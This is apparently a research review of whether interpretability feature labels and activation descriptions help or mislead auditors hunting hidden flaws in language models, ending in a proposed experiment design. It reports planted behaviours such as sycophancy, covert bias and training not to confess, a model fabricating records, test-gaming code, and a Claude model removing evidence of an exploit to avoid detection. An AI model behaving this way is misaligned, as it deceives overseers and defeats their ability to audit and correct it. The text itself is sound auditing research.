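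*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) comes closer to addressing overconfidence because it recorded participants' confidence. Participants read explanations of an AI agent's decisions and guessed what goal the agent was pursuing. Their more confident answers were more often right with one kind of explanation but more often wrong with another. Findings about other kinds of explanation therefore may not hold for feature labels.

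In the forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2*, human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools wrote labels that scored worse than those from EleutherAI's automatic pipeline. But the post also describes some of the pipeline's labels as factually wrong and others as unreadable, so a label with a better score would not always be more useful to an auditor.

The remaining evidence comes from a few studies in which specialists all used the same tool, and from a larger body of work with AI agents. Researchers can run these agents hundreds of times, with and without a tool.

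### Data scientists and hidden data problems

Worries about over-trust are older than feature labels. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes how data scientists used two popular tools that show how much each input, such as a person's age, pushes a prediction up or down. The researchers trained a model on 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and hid several problems in the data. Eleven data scientists then explored the model with one of the tools and a printed tutorial.

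| Hidden problem | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age 38, the average, in place of the real age for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate types of employer | 1 |
| Education recorded in two different columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily (0–30, 30–60, 60–90, over 90) | 3 |

For each problem, the researchers asked a question about the affected column, which directed participants to the right part of the data. Participants still found the problems only a quarter of the time (11 of 44 chances). They did much better when asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today (10 of 11), but anyone could answer that without a tool.

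The duplicate employers are the closest example here to a labelling problem. Ten of the eleven participants apparently took three names for one category to be three separate categories. An auditor could make the same mistake with three differently worded labels for similar features.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. They conclude that data scientists over-trust and misuse these tools, and that few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing suspicious things about it, and even when the researchers had altered the explanations so that they made no sense. More experienced participants did this less. The researchers think people trusted the tools partly because the tools produced graphs and were publicly available.

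That may be right, but all eleven people they observed had a tool. Data scientists without one might have found even fewer problems and been just as willing to use the model. The study is good evidence that people with interpretability tools miss many problems, but it is weaker evidence that the tools are the reason.

### Students exploring a classifier without labels

Kerrigan and colleagues had five Ph.D. students explore a news classifier with SAEfarer, a tool that identifies features by number instead of by name. The sessions are therefore a small sample of what specialists do when they are not given names for the features.

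The students could rank features by the kind of mistake the classifier made, for example by how often it mistook technology articles for business ones. Some looked at features with high error rates and decided that the classifier's mistakes were reasonable. They couldn't tell from a snippet whether the classifier was wrong or the dataset had the wrong answer, so they wanted to see whole articles. Three wanted to search for features by the words that activate them, and most wanted to see every feature active in a given text. So they wanted something like the navigation that labels provide.

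Some also came to doubt the SAE, partly because they had seen features that made no sense to them. One called SAEfarer "a nice tool, for sure" but thought the quality of the SAEs would limit it. Noticing this was useful, and a tidy label above each feature might have made it harder.

The students rated SAEfarer's usability at 79 out of 100 on average, which counts as good. Kerrigan and colleagues wanted to learn how to improve the tool, so they did not plant a flaw in the classifier or score the students' conclusions. The study therefore does not show what the students overlooked, or whether labels would have helped them see it.

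### Three experts looking for bad labels

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to look for faulty labels across all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with 20 example texts, labels from three language models, and automatic scores for each label. The experts decided whether a feature's labels were good and, if not, whether the labels were at fault or the feature had no coherent pattern to describe. Each expert judged 85 to 106 features by hand in about two hours, and a classifier then extended their judgments to the rest.

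By this method, all three experts found that about half of the features were well explained and most of the rest had no coherent pattern. These proportions are rough because the classifier was not very good at imitating the experts. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 later spent about eight hours judging 233 of the features more slowly. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this slower judgment using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight. The experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's extensions of them scored 0.23 to 0.29.

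The comparison with automatic scores is more informative. A rule based only on the scores classed 58% of the incoherent features as well explained and caught only 10%. With the classifier's help, the experts caught 67–87%. But they recognised fewer of the well-explained features (55–75%, against 84% for the rule), so part of their advantage came from being stricter. The researchers also acknowledge that the slower judgment is not an independent truth.

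One expert found a fault that no single label could have revealed. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". The labels were accurate, but the expert saw from the examples that the first feature covered every "sta" word except "state", an arbitrary exception. An auditor who trusted a label about "sta" words would expect the feature to respond to "state" too.

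The order in which the experts read the labels and examples also seemed to matter. Two of them formed their own idea of a feature from its examples before reading the labels. The third read the labels first. For one feature, the labels shared the word "missing", so this expert searched the examples for it, found few matches and marked the labels as faulty. Later, the expert noticed that the examples expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well explained. The same thing happened to this expert with two more features, but never to the other two experts.

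Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and recommend that tools show the evidence first. The expert's error, though, was to reject three good labels by reading them too literally. The labels changed what the expert looked for but did not make the expert more trusting.

Unlike ordinary auditors, these experts knew that their job was to find faulty labels. They were also suspicious of the automatic scores. One disregarded them, one said they had little influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgment because of them. There were only three experts, and they chose their own reading order, so the differences between them could be due to temperament. Kim and colleagues considered a controlled experiment but preferred case studies because the field is new and the task requires a lot of expertise. All three experts saw labels, so their sessions can't show whether labels made anyone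 more accurate or more confident.

### A clean label that explained nothing

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes a specialist audit that nearly went wrong. The audit concerned how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave the keys to" with "Mary". It gets about 92–96% of such sentences right, but when the object is a set of keys, it fails 75–93% of the time.

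One SAE feature tracked these failures almost perfectly and had a clear label on Neuronpedia, so the first version of the paper based its explanation on that feature. The explanation failed every check. Removing the feature did not have the expected effect, and the raw activations predicted the failures just as well without any features. When the analysis was rerun with a different random seed, another feature ranked first.

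The finding about keys held up, but it came from counting the model's mistakes and did not require features. These researchers ran the checks and reported the result, but it is not known how many others accept a clear label without checking it.

### AI agents hunting for hidden behaviours

Experiments with AI agents do have comparison groups. The largest is *AuditBench*, which consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour. They taught it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

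The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. The researchers ran this audit 16 times for each model and tool.

The most successful tools work by prompting the model, without looking inside it. With one tool, the auditor asks a second language model to write up to 100 text openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Other tools make the audited model write the user's side of a conversation or begin its answer with particular words.

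| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text openings written by a second model | 58.0% |
| The user's side of conversations set up by a second model | 53.2% |
| Forced first words chosen by a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
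| Answers with an "honesty" direction strengthened | 22.3% |

Labelled SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model, but they helped considerably with one model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent named this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with labelled features. The labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The researchers picked this example to show that tools can help, and the agent succeeded even more often with the second-model versions of text completion and forced first words, in 15 of 16 runs with each.

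The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On the easiest group of models, the five tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by three or four percentage points. Testing only the easiest models would have made the tools seem more useful than they were.

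The labels may not be responsible for all of this. The SAE came from the ordinary version of Llama, so a planted behaviour may not have had a feature of its own. The tool ran on a fixed set of 50 prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour. The comparison was between labelled features and no features, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the SAE.

### Evidence that agents did not use

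*AuditBench* also tested whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, separately from whether the agent solved the case. The two results often differed, and the researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent saw a relevant label but failed to use it to find the behaviour. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. One of its active features was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is a strong hint, but the label gave only the subject of the behaviour, and the agent still had to think of the behaviour itself. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

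In other cases, a tool misled the agent. Agents that read summaries of earlier tests questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as that the model was trying to preserve itself, and so missed behaviours that an agent with no tool would have found. Strengthening the "honesty" direction also misled agents, because it made models output false confessions of faults. An alarming but irrelevant feature label could presumably mislead a person in a similar way.

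Agents also failed to use good tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could have had the model continue plain text, they never did. The versions with a second model worked better largely because the second model did this work for them. The gap could be smaller today, because Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best current models and more capable agents may need less of this help.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

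A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to spot in a model's activations. If a model has a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but doesn't appear in the conversation. Ordinary misbehaviour is usually caused by something in the conversation, so the active concept won't look out of place.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on misbehaviour of this ordinary kind. They collected odd responses from existing models and had an AI agent find the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B said that the function call `randomNum(10, 2)` returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it returned numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named `max` and `min`, but in only 1 of 30 when they were named `a` and `b`.

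The researchers turned the experiments into a prediction test, similar to those in which people predicted a model's answers from explanations. An AI predictor read a conversation and a proposed edit, then gave the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. It could consult a tool up to five times before answering. The SAE tool showed the 15 most active features, with labels from Neuronpedia, at each of up to 32 tokens per request, so the predictor could see as many as 2,400 labels for one prediction.

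The table shows how well three predictors did on 1,294 edits for Gemma. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen edit that mattered received a higher probability than a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With labelled features | With NLA descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.808 |
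| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.654 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and labelled features and NLA descriptions both made Gemini's predictions worse. Allowing more requests or tokens didn't help, and neither did having another model spend a night improving the instructions.

The tools mainly made Claude more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. With NLA descriptions, Claude recognised 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73%, but 81% of those that didn't, up from 74%. Its ability to tell the two kinds of edit apart (d-prime) was therefore almost the same, at about 1.2 instead of 1.3. The published shares of changed answers imply a similar shift with labelled features, to roughly 66% and 77%. A human auditor with the same tendency would dismiss more real causes, and on a test containing only edits that mattered, the tools would appear only to reduce accuracy.

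Misleading descriptions could convince the predictor. In one case, Gemma was using a tool that looks up a Twitch channel, and it filled in the name "xqc" although the user had not named a channel. NLA descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. In fact, Gemma had copied "xqc" from the default settings of another tool in the prompt. The predictor had considered that explanation more likely before it read the descriptions. In another case, descriptions revealed that Gemma was repeating a memorised explanation of a piece of code, and the predictor changed a wrong answer to a right one.

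Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the NLA descriptions. The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they included a claim that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. SAE labels have the same limitation, since a list of active features contains no statements about causes.

This test put the tools at one disadvantage they would not have in a real audit. Unlike auditors, the predictors could not strengthen or remove a feature to see what happened, because that would have come too close to trying the edit itself. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that nobody needs a tool to answer questions that a quick edit can settle. They regard their result as a bad sign for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so.

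### Audit tests for natural language autoencoders

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLA descriptions do contain information that would otherwise be hard to get. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the age group of a blogger, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They worded each question in 32 ways, and Qwen did better with almost every wording when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. So its activations held knowledge that it could not report directly.

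A more capable auditor may gain less from the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so it had less room to improve.

In another of their tests, which is closer to a real audit, Qwen sometimes made up a record when a tool it needed was broken, without disclosing this. NLA descriptions of its activations could then contain phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that it represented the record as invented. A language model that looked for such signs raised a false alarm on only about 1% of honest transcripts, one of the few published false-alarm rates for text about a model's internal activity. The share of fabrications the method caught varied too much between training runs to show which version of the NLA was best.

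The descriptions were less successful at explaining why a model gave a wrong answer. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark was on the right option every time until the last question, when it was on a wrong one. The descriptions had to show whether the mark had misled Qwen or Qwen would have been wrong anyway. Performance improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of the improvements to the method raised it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, which would also explain why no tool helped in the study by Karvonen and colleagues.

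On some tests, the descriptions became less useful as training went on, even as they got better at reconstructing activations. Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the NLA throughout training for claims that a judge could verify. The NLA then made fewer false claims, but mainly because it became vague. A description like "academic event or presentation announcement" is seldom wrong, and an auditor who repeatedly sees it confirmed may trust the method more without learning anything. Applying the reward only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

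Language models read the descriptions in all these tests. For the question about misleading marks, the reader also had 48 other descriptions with the correct answers, which a human auditor of a new model would not have.

### The case that labels help find flaws

The best argument for labels is that they only have to suggest where to look. If an auditor can question the model afterwards and each lead takes five minutes to check, labels that mislead nine times out of ten could still be worth having, as long as the tenth leads to a flaw that nobody would otherwise have found. The agent that discovered the model's bias against AI regulation used labels this way, asking the model more questions instead of reporting a feature as a finding.

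Human auditors have had successes too. *AuditBench* describes an earlier exercise in which four human teams used a variety of tools to search for a model's hidden objective, and three found it. Anthropic's staff also use NLAs on real models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.8's activations exposed cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer had mentioned. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the evidence of an exploit it had devised, the descriptions characterised this as an attempt to avoid detection. Auditors who read only the models' answers might well have missed these things.

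These examples show that text about a model's internals can start an investigation that finds something real, but they are weaker evidence that the investigation would have failed without it. Karvonen and colleagues took four discoveries from the original NLA paper, described each odd behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving its cause, and asked for the five most likely explanations. One behaviour was the Russian answer to an English message, caused by badly translated training data. Opus 4.1 had the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did in six of ten. For each of the other three behaviours, both models did so in at least eight of ten attempts.

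Someone still has to decide which guess on a good list is right. Labels could in principle help with that, but Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit on this task. The *AuditBench* agents that followed false leads also had less time for questions that would have worked. Labels are therefore most likely to be useful when an auditor has no specific suspicion, the flaw concerns a subject the labels can name, and guesses are quick to check.

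### From an agent's score to a person's confidence

Even if labels helped agents find more flaws, that would not show whether they make people overconfident, partly because of how the tests are scored. In *AuditBench*, a run succeeds if any of ten guesses is right. If a human auditor gave ten different explanations, with 60% confidence in each, and one was right, the run would count as a complete success, even though the auditor was right 10% of the time and overconfident by 50 percentage points.

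All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so agents have no chance to raise a false alarm about a sound model. A higher success rate could therefore mean either that an agent has become better at detecting flaws or that it has become quicker to suspect them.

The predictors in the study by Karvonen and colleagues did state probabilities, and half of their task consisted of edits that made no difference. But the score in the table depends only on the order of those probabilities. If a tool pushed a predictor's probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing their order, the predictor would become much more confident but the score would stay the same.

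Even a perfect measurement of an agent's confidence might not be a good guide to a person's. An agent can read 2,400 labels for one prediction, while a person reads a few and remembers the striking ones. A person may also keep interpreting a feature's examples according to the first label they read, as one of the DECODE experts seems to have done. The effect of labels also differs between AI models, so there is no typical AI reaction to use as a proxy for a human one. The same NLA descriptions left GPT-5.5 and Claude about as accurate as before but made Gemini far less accurate.

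## How to design a study that separates better detection from higher confidence

To test whether feature labels make auditors overconfident, researchers could randomly give labels to some auditors and not others, then compare how often the auditors in each group are right with how sure they are. Most parts of this experiment have precedents in medicine or in research on AI explanations.

### The task and the five conditions

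Each auditor would examine ten language models. A computer would decide at random, with even odds, whether each one has a planted flaw, and the auditors would know the odds. For each model, they would see pages for a dozen features and could ask it 20 questions. They would then state the probability that the model is flawed and describe any flaw they suspect.

The auditor's stated probability that the model is flawed gives both a verdict and a confidence level. An auditor who answers 80% has judged the model flawed with 80% confidence, and one who answers 10% has judged it sound with 90% confidence. The auditor's description of the suspected flaw shows whether they found the actual flaw or suspected the model for the wrong reason. Whoever scores the descriptions should not know which labels the auditor saw.

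| Condition | What the feature pages show | What a comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | top-activating examples and activation values | |
| Placebo labels | the same, with labels that look normal but carry no information | against examples only: the effect of merely seeing a label |
| Correct labels | the same, with accurate labels | against placebo labels: the effect of true information |
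| Wrong labels | the same, with a plausible but wrong label on the most important feature | against placebo labels: the effect of false information |
| Delayed labels | examples only until the auditor has given a first judgment, then labels | against labels shown from the start: the effect of judging first |

The same people should get both correct and wrong labels, because auditors who saw only wrong ones would soon stop believing them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues avoided this problem in a study where 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. In the label experiment, two of each auditor's ten models could have a wrong label. The study would then need only four groups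 for its five conditions, because the auditors with delayed labels would also get a few wrong ones.

### Sound models

The experiment needs sound models as well as flawed ones, because auditors who have only become more suspicious will also flag more sound models as flawed.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, show how much researchers can miss by counting only the flaws an auditor finds. They had an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Of these, 24 had a planted flaw, such as a risk factor that worked in the wrong direction, and 8 did not. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. But it also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check.

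Most of the reports that failed described real irregularities that were smaller than the threshold Liu and Yang had set in advance. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model at all. No real model is perfectly regular, so researchers have to define what counts as a sound model before they start. For example, they could count a model as flawed if it recommends one brand of headphones in more than 5% of relevant answers, and tell the auditors about this threshold.

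The sound models also need the same kind of training as the flawed ones. Otherwise auditors could learn to recognise recent training on a narrow subject instead of the flaw itself. For example, if a flawed model promotes one brand of headphones, its sound counterpart could be trained on headphone reviews that favour no brand. Other giveaways are easy to miss. Before their first audit, Liu and Yang noticed that error messages from the auditor's tool revealed the layer of code that added the planted flaw.

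### What wrong labels reveal

Suppose that 80% of labels are right. Auditors are correct about 85% of models when the label is right, 40% when it is wrong, and 70% when they have no labels. With labels, their average accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 85\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 76\%$$

The labels raised accuracy by six points on average but lowered it by 30 points when they were wrong. A study would miss this harm if it used only correct labels, which raised accuracy by 15 points, or if it reported only the average.

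If the auditors are 85% confident regardless of whether the label is right, their confidence matches their average accuracy when it is right and exceeds it by 45 points when it is wrong. Over all cases they are overconfident by an average of nine points, which obscures the much larger error when labels are wrong. With these figures, labels improve average accuracy as long as more than two thirds of them are right.

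A loss of 30 points is plausible. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Some wrong labels should make a flawed model look harmless, and others should make a sound model look suspicious. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested both kinds of error on 90 chest X-rays, using made-up AI results that missed four cancers and reported eight that did not exist. They analysed the answers of five radiologists. On the four missed cancers, the radiologists failed to ask for a follow-up scan 2.7% of the time without AI and 33.0% with it. On the eight false alarms, they asked for an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time without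 AI and 86.0% with it. Their confidence hardly changed, although the researchers had predicted it would rise. People can therefore follow a wrong result without becoming noticeably surer of themselves, so the experiment has to measure accuracy and confidence separately.

Auditors must also be able to discover that a label is wrong. Feitelson criticises a well-known programming experiment in which code that found the smallest of several numbers stored it under the name `max`. The only clue that the name was wrong was the variable's starting value, which even careful readers could easily miss. For each wrong label, researchers should decide in advance which evidence would expose it and make sure auditors can find that evidence by reading the examples or questioning the model. The best source of wrong labels is probably a real labelling pipeline, because its mistakes are the ones auditors will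 meet in practice.

Sorting real labels into right and wrong ones is difficult when the subject is rare, because raters' false positives can outnumber their correct detections. Oikarinen and colleagues measured a 13% error rate among online raters. If 10 of 1,000 images show lizards, a single rater with this error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them, but would also mark about 129 images that contain no lizard. A majority vote among three raters would cut the error rate to about 5% if their mistakes were independent, but false positives would still far outnumber correct detections. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely each image is to show the subject.

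### Placebo labels

Placebos can reveal that people are succeeding for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), Dinu, Bigham and Kolter asked 796 people online which of two models would better predict the prices of Airbnb listings. Each person saw bar charts of how important each fact about a listing was to the two models, but for some people the charts showed random numbers.

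| Explanation | Correct with the basic data | Correct with extra categories in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

(Ridge and lasso regression are simple models that supply their own importances. SHAP is a method that calculates importances for more complex models.)

With the extra categories, people who saw random importances did better than the 50% expected from guessing, and better than people who saw two of the three real explanations. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants picked the model with the smaller displayed error, even though the instructions told them not to rely on it. Doing so would have given the right answer in six of the ten cases with extra categories and five of the ten without. If there had been no placebo group, the researchers might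 have credited the explanations with some of this success.

A study needs a group with no labels as well as a placebo group, because the placebo may itself do harm. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age to start claiming a US state pension. One third practised with useful explanations, one third with placebo explanations that contained nothing new, and one third with none. People found the useful and placebo explanations equally satisfying. On a later test without explanations, the useful-explanation group made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but not significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanations (p = 0.073). The placebo seems to have made people slightly worse, though not significantly so, and comparing the useful explanations with it alone would have overstated their benefit.

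Good placebo labels are hard to write. Vague phrases that fit almost any feature, such as "terms with contextual emphasis", are probably better than real labels that have been shuffled, as Lukassen and colleagues did with their narratives. Shuffled labels would have the right length and style, but "cake recipes" above 20 advertisements for headphones is obviously wrong, so the study would test how people react to nonsense. Feitelson gives similar advice about code, where unrelated variable names such as `superman` distract readers.

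Auditors must also find the placebo believable. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial planned for 25 Chinese hospitals, in which radiologists will look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) using either a real AI system or a sham one. In an earlier test, the real system detected 93% of patients with aneurysms and the sham only 2%, but both raised false alarms for about a fifth of healthy patients, so radiologists who see an occasional false alarm can't easily tell which system they have. The researchers will also measure how well radiologists can guess which one they used.

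A label experiment should end with a similar question about how informative the labels seemed. Bernstein and colleagues excluded a sixth radiologist who had not fully believed the cover story. In a larger study, such exclusions could distort the comparison, because the most perceptive auditors are the most likely to recognize a placebo. Researchers should therefore report the results with and without the auditors who doubted the labels.

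### Prior beliefs

People judge explanations partly by whether the conclusion fits what they already believe, a tendency called belief bias. An auditor who expects models to flatter users may correctly report flattery without learning anything from the features.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, controlled for this by using models of different quality. People read a question and a short text, and predicted which words a model would pick as the answer. One model usually answered well. The other followed a silly rule, picking the first occurrence in the text of the question's last word. Some people also saw the words that had most influenced the model, according to either integrated gradients or plain gradients.

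| Predictions that matched the model's answer | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Model with the silly rule | 16% | 58% | 69% |

Integrated gradients looked like the better method with the good model, but plain gradients did better with the silly model, where common sense didn't help. Without explanations, people gave the true answer 48% of the time for the silly model, even though they saw the model's answer after each question.

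In a second experiment, people used the explanations to choose the better of two models. Plain gradients and integrated gradients both worked well when one model was good and the other silly. When one was good and the other mediocre, people were right 85% of the time with plain gradients and 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing.

The label experiment should likewise include both flaws that auditors would expect, such as flattery, and flaws that nobody would guess, such as recommending one brand of headphones only to people who mention a dog. If labels help with the expected flaws but not the unexpected ones, they may mostly be reminding auditors of what they already suspected. González and colleagues also suggest using invented topics, about which people have no prior beliefs.

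### Scoring stated probabilities

Auditors need a reason to report the probability they actually believe. A bonus equal to the probability they assigned to the correct answer would reward them for exaggerating. Under that rule, an auditor who thinks a model has a 70% chance of being flawed can expect a bonus of $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by reporting 100%.

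A scoring rule is proper if people can expect the best score by stating what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a flawed model and 0 for a sound one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

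Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. To see why the rule is proper, suppose an auditor believes that the probability is $q$ but states $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The auditor can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when $p = q$. An auditor who is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. Cautious people may still move their answers towards 50% to avoid a very bad score. To reduce this, researchers can use the score to set the chance of winning a fixed bonus instead of the bonus's size.

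The Brier score combines two things that this experiment has to keep apart. If researchers group the judgments by stated probability, they can split the score into

$$B = \text{calibration error} - \text{separation} + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

where $\bar{o}$ is the share of all models that are flawed. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of models in that group that are flawed. Separation is the average squared gap between each group's share and $\bar{o}$, so it is large when auditors give high probabilities to different models from the ones that get low probabilities and these really do differ. If half the models are flawed, the last term is 0.25.

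The table shows four hypothetical auditors. Each gives only two answers, which add up to 100% (for example, 90% and 10%), and is equally accurate with both.

| Auditor | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Labels raise only confidence | 70% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Labels raise accuracy, and confidence even more | 80% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
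| Labels raise both equally | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

If labels raise only confidence, the auditor gets the same Brier score as someone who answers 50% every time. But the auditor who is 80% accurate and 90% confident scores better than the one without labels, despite being overconfident. The Brier score alone would not show this overconfidence, so researchers should report both of its parts, along with d-prime, which they can calculate from the verdicts.

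### How many auditors

Suppose auditors are right 65% of the time without labels, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgments they need in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.65 \times 0.35 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.75 - 0.65)^2} \approx 325$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. But ten judgments by one auditor are not independent, because some auditors are better than others. If each auditor makes $m$ judgments with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ judgments are worth only

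$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Liu and Yang used this formula for their repeated audits of the same model. With ten judgments per auditor and a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 618. That is 62 auditors per group and 248 for all four groups.

Giving each auditor more models reduces the number of auditors needed, but only up to a point. With 50 models each, the study would still need 39 auditors per group, and no number of models would bring this below 33. Smaller effects require far more auditors, with about 261 per group needed to detect a rise from 65% to 70%. Wrong labels are easier to study if they do a lot of harm, since about 40 independent judgments per group are enough to detect a fall from 70% to 40%. With two wrong labels each, 62 auditors would supply 124 judgments.

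A rise in confidence is often easier to detect than a rise in accuracy. If auditors' average confidence varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points, 36 auditors per group are enough to detect a ten-point rise. If labels raise both confidence and accuracy by ten points, a study with 40 auditors per group would probably detect the rise in confidence but would miss the rise in accuracy about 40% of the time. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that labels raise only confidence. To avoid this error, the main test should be whether overconfidence differs between the groups, not whether one change is significant and the other is not.

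Researchers who want to conclude that labels make no difference need a further test. Lukassen and colleagues decided in advance that a change of up to about five percentage points in accuracy would count as no practical difference, then calculated the probability that the true effect lay within that range. For one comparison without a significant difference, that probability was only 35%, so the data were far from showing that the explanations had no effect.

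These calculations also assume that the models are interchangeable, which they won't be. In the experiment by Dinu and colleagues, differences between cases affected accuracy more than differences between people did. They estimated both with the model

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \text{logit}^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{person}} + \beta_{\text{case}} + X\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is a person's ability, $\beta$ is how easy the case is, and $X\theta$ covers the experimental conditions and everything else. (The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability.) A label study could use the same approach, but it also needs many different models. Two hundred auditors who all judge the same six would show how labels work for those six. *AuditBench* could supply the flawed models, but researchers would have to make the sound ones themselves.

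### Specialists and time

Four groups of 62 would require 248 interpretability specialists, and there may not be that many willing to take part. The work is also slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, people needed an average of 25 minutes for two features, and Kerrigan and colleagues spent two hours with each participant, mostly on training and practice. If each auditor needed three hours, the study would take 744 auditor hours.

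In a crossover design, each auditor works with labels on some models and without them on others. This would need fewer people because comparing auditors with themselves largely cancels out differences in ability. With five models in each condition and the same assumptions as before, the study would need about 59 auditors in total, rather than 124 split between two groups, provided labels affect everyone similarly. The drawback is that auditors who have already used labels will remember what they learned to look for when they work without them. Researchers should randomise the order, use different models in each session, and check whether the order made a difference. Bernstein and colleagues left at least a month between sessions, but all their radiologists worked without AI first, so the effect of AI is hard to separate from the effect of having seen the same images before.

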